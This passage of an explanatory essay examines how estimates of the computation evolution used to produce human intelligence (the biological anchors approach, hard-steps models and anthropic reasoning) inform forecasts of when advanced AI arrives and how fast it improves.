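# The Cost of Evolving Intelligence and the Cost of Engineering It: What the Comparison Says About When and How Fast Advanced AI Arrives

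## What is being compared

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan over hundreds of millions of years, while AI developers are deliberately building machine intelligence over decades. Forecasters have long used the first process as a guide to the second, because the effort it took to evolve a human brain might indicate the effort needed to build a machine with similar abilities. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report uses several biological quantities, each as a rough guide to the computation that training such a system might need.

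The comparison needs a unit that applies to both evolution and engineering, and most of the literature uses computation. Years don't work as a unit because a year of evolution and a year of work in a data centre have almost nothing in common.

### Counting computation in machines and brains

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures total computation, while FLOP/s measures computation per second, and people often confuse the two. The quantities are so large that people mostly compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A V100, a computer chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can perform roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 newer chips that the company xAI assembled can in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, six orders of magnitude more.

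Brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so the statement that a human brain "performs" 10^15 FLOP/s is shorthand for the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. The usual source for the number is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. You can study the steel bridge and work out that 100,000 bricks would certainly do the same job, but this doesn't tell you the smallest number that would, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains.

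The main way to estimate such a number is to count signals between brain cells. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, which gives about 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. The next step is to multiply by the number of FLOP needed to reproduce one signal's effect on the receiving cell. Using a hundred FLOP per signal instead of one raises the top of the range to about 10^17. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a deliberately high estimate from 2005, allowed a thousand calculations per signal, assumed much faster firing, and arrived at 10^19.

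Other methods give different answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to replace the retina, whose function is comparatively well understood, and scaled up to about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Physics also sets a rough upper limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and at that minimum a brain running on 20 watts could erase only about 2×10^22 bits per second. After considering these methods, Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These estimates are one person's judgment, formed after conversations with more than 30 experts who disagreed with each other.

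The uncertainty is this wide because nobody knows which biological details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. How much detail a model of the worm can leave out is still an open question, so it is hard to be confident about the answer for the human brain.

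Some published ranges are wider still. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements for emulating a human brain "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith reports that the same roadmap runs up to 10^43 for a simulation that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. But an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, which is a stricter requirement than the one that matters here, matching the brain's performance by any method. The upper figures are therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty in the 10^15 estimate, though that uncertainty still covers several orders of magnitude and carries over into anything calculated from brain FLOP/s.

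Besides FLOP/s, a machine needs memory and the ability to move information quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate. If they aren't, a computer that matches the brain's estimated FLOP/s may still fall well short of the brain's performance.

### Three costs

"How much computation does human intelligence take?" has at least three answers, because there are three things one might be paying for.

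The *search cost* is what it takes to find a design that works, failed attempts included. For humans this is the computation of all the nervous systems that lived and died on the way to the modern brain. The *learning cost* is what one brain or one model spends on acquiring its knowledge and skills, once it has a design. The *running cost* is what the finished brain or model uses per second while it works. Cotra gives a rough figure for each in the human case:

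- Search cost: about 10^41 FLOP, for all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.
- Learning cost: about 10^24 FLOP, for one brain from birth to around age 32.
- Running cost: about 10^15 FLOP/s.

The first and second lines differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. The third is a rate, so comparing it with either requires specifying a length of time. The second line is the third multiplied by a billion seconds.

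Search and learning also differ in how often they have to be repeated. Evolution did the search once, and every human alive shares the result, but each person has to learn afresh because nobody inherits an education. Training a machine is more like the search in this respect, because a developer can train a model once and make as many copies as there are chips to run them.

These quantities are easy to confuse. Early forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil relied heavily on the date at which affordable hardware would match the brain's FLOP/s. The standard objection is that hardware of the right speed is useless without the right software, and in machine learning the software is produced by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as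 much. Cotra likens the brain's FLOP/s to the energy that an artefact consumes in use, and its lifetime FLOP to the energy needed to manufacture it. Knowing a car's fuel consumption is not enough to work out how much energy it took to build the car, let alone to invent cars.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection acts on genetic differences between individuals in a population. These differences arise partly from errors in copying DNA and partly from sexual reproduction, which reshuffles the parents' genes. Some affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Because offspring inherit their parents' genes, variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Over many generations, the population moves through the space of possible genomes towards those that build better survivors and breeders. In this sense, evolution is "a really big search algorithm", according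 to a 2022 explainer from the research group Epoch AI. It searches for genomes, which contain much less information than brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little to list the strengths of 10^14 or more synapses one by one. It contains instructions for growing a brain, which then has to learn. Cotra accordingly describes evolution as a search over compact genomes that code for large brains.

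A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which play a role loosely like that of synapse strengths. Training starts with the parameters set at random. In the example that Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses for lay readers, the network receives a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", and after each one it changes its internal wiring slightly so that the right answer becomes more likely on similar pictures. Gradient descent is the rule for making those changes. The developers choose a loss function L, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad and small when they are good. Calculus then yields the gradient of L, written ∇L, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The computer moves every parameter a small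 step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − η × ∇L

Here η is the size of the step. In practice the computer averages over a batch of examples before each step, and a long training run repeats the step many times. Mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas each gradient step moves all the parameters at once in a calculated direction of improvement.

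There is no agreement on which biological process a training run resembles. It resembles evolution in that it begins from random values and ends with a capable system. It also resembles a childhood, because it adjusts connection strengths inside an existing structure, with the researchers who designed that structure standing in for evolution. Epoch AI treats this as a basic ambiguity in the idea of "training" a brain. The human precedent for a training run is 10^41 FLOP if the comparison is to evolution and 10^24 FLOP if it is to childhood. Much of the disagreement about what biology implies for AI is about whether to use one of these comparisons or something in between.

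### Effective compute

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability in AI falls over time as methods improve. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers "software progress", on the ground that much of the gain may come from better training data and not from better algorithms. To put better methods and bigger computers on one scale, forecasters multiply them:

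effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a base year

In an illustration from Open Philanthropy's work on AI takeoff, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Any estimate of the computation needed for advanced AI therefore has to specify a base year for the software. Cotra's estimates of training requirements are for 2020 methods.

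The physical computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The software factor is much harder to measure, because developers often do not publish how much computation they used and because tests of ability keep becoming too easy. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At these central figures, effective compute would be growing about fiftyfold a year.

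The efficiency gain may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without many of the period's innovations, which accounted for less than a factor of ten in their small-scale tests. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network for handling text, to the Transformer, the type behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a better one. The experiments used models that are tiny by current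 standards, so the conclusions about large ones depend on extrapolating a long way. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a FLOP in 2023 could replace many more 2012 FLOP for a company with a huge computer than for a university laboratory. A single figure for "effective compute" is convenient but leaves out that difference.

### Two questions about timing

People use the comparison with evolution to try to answer two questions. One is in what year transformative AI will first exist (the arrival date). The other is how quickly AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it (takeoff speed).

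The date the transition to advanced AI starts and the speed at which it happens can vary independently. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold every year, and that AI needs a thousand times more of it to do every job in the economy than to do a fifth of them. Going from a fifth to all then takes three years. If the starting threshold is 10^35 FLOP rather than 10^29, the transition starts six years later but still takes three years. Evidence about the height of the threshold, which the 10^41 FLOP figure is meant to provide, therefore doesn't help estimate the speed. Evidence about how much more compute is needed to get from one level of ability to the next could change the estimated speed a great deal without changing the start date.

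The separation is less clean in practice, because AI that can do only some AI research may already raise the growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that later forecasting models, including one by the researcher Tom Davidson, adopted Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added this feedback, which both brings the arrival date forward and speeds up what follows. But getting from one answer to the other takes extra assumptions about how much progress additional research effort produces and whether a shortage of chips would limit it. These assumptions can't be derived from the total amount of computation in evolutionary history.

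## Does the fact that intelligence evolved show that it is easy to produce?

The computation in evolutionary history is a useful guide for engineers only if a similar effort would usually produce intelligence. If intelligence appears on most planets that have had animals for half a billion years, the nervous systems in Earth's past give a fair idea of how much computation the search takes. But if it appears on only one such planet in a trillion, Earth's record shows only how much computation an extremely lucky search used.

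People drew conclusions about AI from evolution long before anyone tried to estimate how much computation evolution used, and at first they said little about the role of luck.

### From birds to aeroplanes

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, held that biology and technology face the same design problem. Finding the best arrangement of many parts means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Both avoid this by working in stages, so that small assemblies become the components of larger ones. In biology, amino acids make up proteins, proteins make up cells, and so on up to whole animals. Moravec concluded that a device too hard for human technology to design should be absent from nature as well, so anything that evolved can't be impossibly hard to design. He drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats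 and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Moravec thought AI researchers lacked processing power, much as early aircraft designers had lacked a light enough engine. Their computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human vision and hearing. In his essay, Moravec suggested that the gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade". Human equivalence did not arrive by then. People could tell from birds that flight was possible, but they could not have used birds to predict when the aeroplane would be invented.

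Moravec's emphasis on hardware drew immediate criticism. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply to a companion paper, archived under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that existing ideas would probably be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggested that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Moravec continued to compare the speeds of the two processes, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) he estimated that computers' capacity to handle information was growing about ten million times as fast as nervous systems grew during human evolution.

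The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. "Before long" means within centuries, a much looser deadline than Moravec's. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to get the same result much faster.

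Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to answer the objection that evolution had help that engineers can't copy. This makes the second premise easier to accept, because it now covers only the case in which evolution had no such help. But the first premise now claims more, because it rules out supernatural intervention, non-mechanical processes and, on Chalmers's own reading, extraordinary luck. Few biologists would worry about the first two, but luck is harder to dismiss because an extremely improbable sequence of mutations breaks no law of nature.

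### Two arguments with a premise in common

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give the most thorough examination of this reasoning. They point out that the evolution of human intelligence does not show that engineers must use evolution to produce it, and they separate two arguments that earlier writers had treated as one.

The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers use to solve it:

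1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will probably build human-level AI before too long. It rests on the claim that a search through the space of possible algorithms can, without too much trouble, find one that produces human-level intelligence on affordable hardware.

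The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to apply as much selection, on a human timescale, as natural history did. A genetic algorithm is a program that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions in imitation of natural selection. If computers do become that fast, engineers can produce intelligence by repeating a process already known to work.

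The weak point in the argument from problem difficulty is the assumption that a task blind selection can manage is also within reach of a research laboratory. Human cleverness and the new tricks AI researchers keep finding might justify that assumption, but the history of life is not evidence for either. Shulman and Bostrom warn that simply assuming researchers are clever enough comes close to assuming the conclusion. And if researchers are so clever that they could solve problems blind evolution couldn't, the evolutionary evidence is unnecessary. The argument is therefore useful only to someone who thinks engineers can match natural selection but isn't sure they can do much better.

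Carl Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and comparatively easy for a modern civilisation. People can plan and use theory, while natural selection can only try variations close to what already exists. But these are all engineering successes. Engineers have yet to design from scratch anything like a blade of grass, which builds more of itself out of air, water and soil. Shulman allows in the slides that the speed-up from intelligent search may vary from problem to problem, and he doesn't say there how large it would be for intelligence.

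The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on an enormous amount of computing rather than on anyone's cleverness. Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward simulation of the nervous systems in evolutionary history would stay out of reach even after another century of hardware progress at the historical rate, unless engineers could make the search many orders of magnitude more efficient. They could not say how much more efficient to expect the search to become, so they turned to the argument from problem difficulty.

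Both arguments fail if evolving intelligence was hard. Engineers who set out to repeat evolution might then have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one where intelligence evolves.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence is not a good reason to accept the "non-hard" premise. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds to show why.

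In the world they call *Non-hard Intelligence*, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to brains like ours. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life evolves human-level intelligence. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

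In both worlds, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because the other planets have no one to ask it. This is an observation selection effect, and it means that we can't tell which of the two worlds we live in just from the fact that humans evolved.

Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Shulman's slides give the example of sonar, which bats and dolphins have. People could easily have found themselves on a planet without sonar, so its presence here is a sign that it isn't very hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence in humans doesn't support the same conclusion, so an engineer can't infer from bats and humans that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to produce.

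### Two rules for reasoning about observers

How much to learn from one's own existence is an open problem in philosophy. Two rules dominate the discussion.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in your reference class. A reference class is a group you belong to, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings", and SSA does not specify which one to use.

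The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence. Other things being equal, it favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room, knowing the set-up. You find that your room is one of the first ten and are asked how the coin landed.

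On SSA alone, heads and tails are equally likely before you see the number. If the coin landed heads, all ten people are in rooms 1 to 10. If it landed tails, only ten people in a thousand are. The low number is therefore a hundred times more likely on heads:

P(heads, given a room from 1 to 10) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

This gives odds of 100 to 1 for heads, but only if the reference class includes the people in the higher rooms. If it includes only the people in rooms 1 to 10, the room number is no evidence about the coin and the odds stay even.

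With SIA added, you favour tails by 100 to 1 before you look at your room number, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. A low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and you think heads and tails are equally likely. Adding SIA also has the advantage that the choice of reference class stops mattering. A wider class gets a boost for containing more observers, but it loses exactly as much because your own situation is a smaller part of it.

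SSA supports the selection-effect objection in the case of intelligence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is no evidence either way. But under SSA you can still learn from traits that observers don't need. If you initially thought echolocation was equally likely to appear on 1% or 100% of comparable inhabited planets, finding it on Earth should make you think 100% is a hundred times as likely as 1%.

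SIA gives a drastically different answer. If intelligence were not hard to evolve, there would be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour Non-hard Intelligence by that factor. Even if biologists then discovered evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard.

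SIA doesn't quite imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers who see what we see. We see a planet on which intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, fewer civilisations would find themselves on such an old planet. We also see no aliens. If intelligent life were common and able to spread, it might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore fits best with the view that intelligence appears fairly reliably but typically takes billions of years, and that something then stops civilisations from spreading. SIA also complicates this conclusion by making it much more likely that we are living in a computer simulation, in which case the empty sky may not be real.

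Critics object that all this comes from almost no evidence. SIA gives a near-certain answer to a question about biology before considering any evidence from animals. It also implies that if you assign any positive probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that it does. Shulman's slides describe the drawback of accepting SIA as "counterintuitive bullet-biting". In a LessWrong thread on the paper, one reader replied that the infinity result is a reason to be careful with infinity, not to give up SIA. That is a fair reply to the infinity objection, but it doesn't help with the bet, which involves only finite numbers. Anyone who thinks fossils and animal behaviour should matter to the question has to see how much they show under SSA.

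### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find at least one line of descent leading to intelligence on their planet, but not that they will find others. If complex learning and tool use evolved separately in animals that are not our ancestors, luck in the human line can't explain those cases.

Moravec emphasized in 1976 that intelligence evolved independently in separate lineages. His essay describes a film in which an octopus faces a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl and returns to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Shulman and Bostrom cite newer research for the same point. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses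 evolved large central nervous systems, with memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty, without prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant line separated about 100 million years ago, and one review of elephants' tool use, number sense and self-recognition in mirrors suggests that they are comparable to the non-human great apes.

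Once animals with simple nervous systems existed, evolution produced fairly high intelligence several times. This counts against any theory that the difficulty lies in getting from a worm's intelligence to a crow's. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each particular way it might be hard, so ruling some of them out should lower it.

How much it should fall depends on whether the animals are good stand-ins for our ancestors. An octopus may do clever things with a kind of brain that evolution could never extend to human level. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player, but their methods don't carry over to most other tasks.

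The animals also share a great deal with us, and comparing them with us can't reveal whether those shared features took luck to produce. We all live on the same planet under the same Sun, and we all inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and so might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Even eyes, which seem easy to evolve because they arose separately in many lineages, all use light-sensitive proteins from the opsin family and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nerve cells might have been just as important to everything that evolved later. This possibility matters for AI because engineers might need whatever makes neurons work so well, whereas they don't need a planet with suitable geology. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons have predicted the behavior of real ones impressively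 well, though the models could still be missing something subtle.

The evidence also doesn't extend to human-level intelligence, of which we have only one example. This may mean that the last steps towards it were hard to evolve. But the first species to develop technology tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, as humans apparently did with the other hominids. Most civilisations would then find no other species as intelligent as themselves, even if those steps were easy.

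### Carter's argument from timing

When humans appeared is also evidence, because observers do not need to evolve late. If intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, that would have been a strong sign that it evolves easily, but humans appeared after about four-fifths of the period had passed.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from this in 1983 that intelligence usually fails to evolve on planets like ours. His argument compares three lengths of time: the average time intelligence would take to evolve if it had unlimited time, the time it took on Earth, and the time Earth stays habitable. Nobody knows the first, and it has no obvious reason to be close to the lifetime of a star. It could be a few million years or vastly longer, and only a narrow range of the possibilities lies between one and ten billion years. If the average were much shorter than the habitable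 period, intelligence should have appeared when the Earth was young. This leaves mainly the possibilities in which the average is much longer. Observers would still find that intelligence had evolved within their planet's habitable period, because otherwise they would not exist.

Carter supposed that the difficulty lay in a few *hard steps*, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explains their odd behaviour with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. You have an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and only attempts that open all five in time are reported. In one successful run the times, in order of length, were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can pick out the two easy locks from these times, but you can't tell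 the three hard ones apart, even though one of them is a hundred times harder than another. Replacing the hardest with a lock that takes a million years on average would make almost no difference to the times in successful runs.

If a lock has only a tiny chance of opening in any given minute, then in the rare hours when it does open, it is about as likely to open in one minute as in another. Hard steps therefore fall roughly at random over the time available, whatever their difficulty, so the gaps between them and the time left after the last one all have about the same average length. This makes it possible to estimate how many hard steps there were.

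If all the steps are hard and must happen in order, the chance of completing *n* of them within a time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is then

(t / T)^n

Recent estimates suggest that the Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so t/T is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did. With seven it is 21%, the figure Hanson obtained. With twenty it is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. Carter settled on one or two hard steps because he believed that the Earth would stay habitable until the Sun left its present phase, which meant that only half the time had passed.

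Under the same model, if there were seven hard steps and the last was completed when humans appeared, the other six would be scattered over roughly the previous four billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would be less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that this period contained at most one hard step.

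That is encouraging for AI, but less so than it may appear, because the timing evidence limits the number of hard steps but barely limits how hard each one was. A single step with one chance in 10^1000 would leave much the same record as a step with one chance in ten, so Hard Intelligence remains possible. The evidence does exclude a history in which selection effects sped up evolution hundreds or thousands of times along the way.

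If there were only a few hard steps, the difficulty of engineering intelligence depends heavily on which they were. The origin of life and the origin of multicellular animals are obvious candidates, and engineers can skip both because they already have computers. A hard step in the design of brains would be a much bigger problem for them. The model allows for one in the last 6 million years, and Carter's original list included a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

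Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that the model can't detect. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that few types can be extended to human-level intelligence, and that whichever type appears first keeps out the others. Most planets would then reach a dead end early. The few lucky planets would have an ordinary-looking history, with no long delay to show that anything unlikely had happened.

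### Were there any hard steps?

Geobiologists and astronomers have recently questioned the basis of the model. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) begin with the evidence for it. They take the five most popular of the proposed steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, unlike image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times. The steps are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gaps are only two to three times the shortest, which is roughly the even spacing that the model predicts.

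The spacing is weaker support than it looks. Carter's followers have proposed different lists of steps, one with ten, and five events chosen from the whole history of life can look evenly spaced whether or not the theory is right. A trait that appears to have evolved once may also have evolved several times in lineages that later died out. In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to answer this objection by counting only traits that depend on many genes, reasoning that these should leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that had them.

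Mills and colleagues mainly criticize an earlier step in the reasoning. Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed intelligence on Earth, so he dismissed the idea that it evolves quickly. They propose that conditions on Earth caused the delay. For most of Earth's history, the surface environment was unsuitable for humans, and at first also for some of their necessary forerunners, such as complex cells and animals. Each transition became possible only after slow geological and biological change had created the right conditions, and it may then have been quite likely. In a statement in Live Science's *'Perhaps it's only a matter of time'*, Mills says that humans evolved "on time", neither early nor late.

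Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it. Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a sequence of roughly three to nine hard steps explains the main facts of Earth's history reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Shulman and Bostrom had also noted that built-in delays, such as the hundreds of millions of years microbes needed to put oxygen into the air, tighten the limit on the number of hard steps.

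The alternative is the more hopeful of the two for AI, because engineers don't have to wait for a suitable atmosphere. If the long delay before humans was mostly geological, then the "non-hard" premise is true and much of the time evolution took has nothing to do with the difficulty of designing a mind. But the paper is about planets and contains little about algorithms. Even if intelligence is probable on a planet after four billion years, evolution may still have needed an enormous search to find it.

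### How much luck could add to the search cost

If evolution on a planet like Earth usually fails to produce intelligence, then 10^41 FLOP is usually not enough, and the estimate of the compute needed should be higher. The researcher Ege Erdil concluded that the correction is likely to be within six orders of magnitude, according to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unpolished draft from a 2023 mentorship programme. This would put the compute needed between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

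Erdil's correction of six orders of magnitude is surprisingly small. It uses Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand rapidly through space. In the model's middle scenario, one such civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets, so an engineer who had to simulate all of those planets would need 10^20 times as much computation. Erdil's correction is smaller because it also uses John Schulman's point that one long computation is far more useful than many short ones running side by side (John Schulman is a different person from Carl Shulman).

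Under the hard-steps formula with six steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of a success somewhere, while doubling the time on one planet multiplies its chance by 2^6, or 64. To make up for odds of one in 10^20, an engineer would have to lengthen the search by a factor of about 10^(20/n), where n is the number of hard steps. Intelligence on Earth had to evolve before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, but a simulation has no such deadline.

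| Number of hard steps | Approximate increase in the length of the search |
|---|---|
| 12 | 50 times |
| 6 | 2,000 times |
| 3 | 5 million times |
| 2 | 10^10 times |
| 1 | 10^20 times |

Hanson's plausible range of 3 to 12 steps gives corrections of roughly two to seven orders of magnitude, while Carter's original one or two steps would give ten to twenty. Fewer hard steps make the correction larger because each step must account for more of the improbability. The figure of one in 10^20 is also inferred from Hanson's model, not observed. With the odds in Hard Intelligence, even six steps would add more than 160 orders of magnitude. Erdil's figure of six is therefore a result within one model and does not limit how lucky the Earth could have been.

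Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. Perhaps everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be around 300 million years apart, so none is likely to have occurred in so short a period, and any luck would have been needed only for things that AI developers don't need. This goes further than Shulman and Bostrom, who allow for one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. The disagreement is about when a step to human intelligence first became possible. If only a species that already had an ape's brain could have taken it, the wait was a few million years, which is suspiciously short for a hard step. If many earlier animals could have taken it, the wait may have been hundreds of millions of years, and the fact that it ended recently shows nothing about how hard the step was.

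## How much computation evolution used

Any correction for luck has to start from an estimate of how much computation evolution used on Earth. The usual estimate, 10^41 FLOP, is the product of three rough numbers. Cotra chose these numbers without looking into them closely and expected that more research could easily improve them.

### Counting worms

The method is to multiply the time since the first neurons appeared by the combined rate at which all nervous systems were computing at a typical moment.

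Almost all animals have neurons, so the first neurons probably appeared around the time animals split from other life with complex cells. Cotra dates the split to about 600 million years ago, but a few lines later refers to a billion years. At about 3×10^7 seconds per year, these figures come to about 2×10^16 and 3×10^16 seconds, but the calculation uses 10^16.

The amount of computation at one moment comes from animals alive today. There are somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, the small worms that include *C. elegans*. Each *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra allows a worm 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. Taking the middle of the population range gives

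10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each add up to 7×10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms. But humans have been this numerous for only a moment of evolutionary time. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and their brains would have contributed at most a thousandth of what the worms did. Cotra therefore treats the average animal in our evolutionary past as a nematode and assumes that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. The total is then

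10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra describes these animals as our ancestors, but the population figure covers every nematode alive today, and those are only very distantly related to us. The result is a rough total for the whole animal kingdom that counts only nematodes, and leaving out insects makes a noticeable difference.

### Counting insect neurons

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier, but they counted neurons instead of animals. Most of the computation in a genetic algorithm usually goes into testing the candidates, and testing a candidate mind plausibly means letting its brain develop, learn and act. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many neurons the computer has to simulate. Bacteria and similar organisms outnumber insects by more than a hundred billion to one, but they have no neurons to simulate.

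About 10^19 insects are alive today. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and a honeybee just under 10^6, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom give every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, which brings the total to 10^25.

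They also ask a slightly different question from Cotra's. They want to know how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running a billion times faster than life did. Their printed answer is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and the range is so wide because a neuron can be simulated in more or less detail. The most detailed models they consider need about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, and the top of the range follows from that:

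10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

The bottom of the range doesn't follow from their inputs. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and they say that more abstract models, which treat groups of neurons together, could take two or three orders of magnitude less. That leaves between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron. Even with the lower value,

10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s

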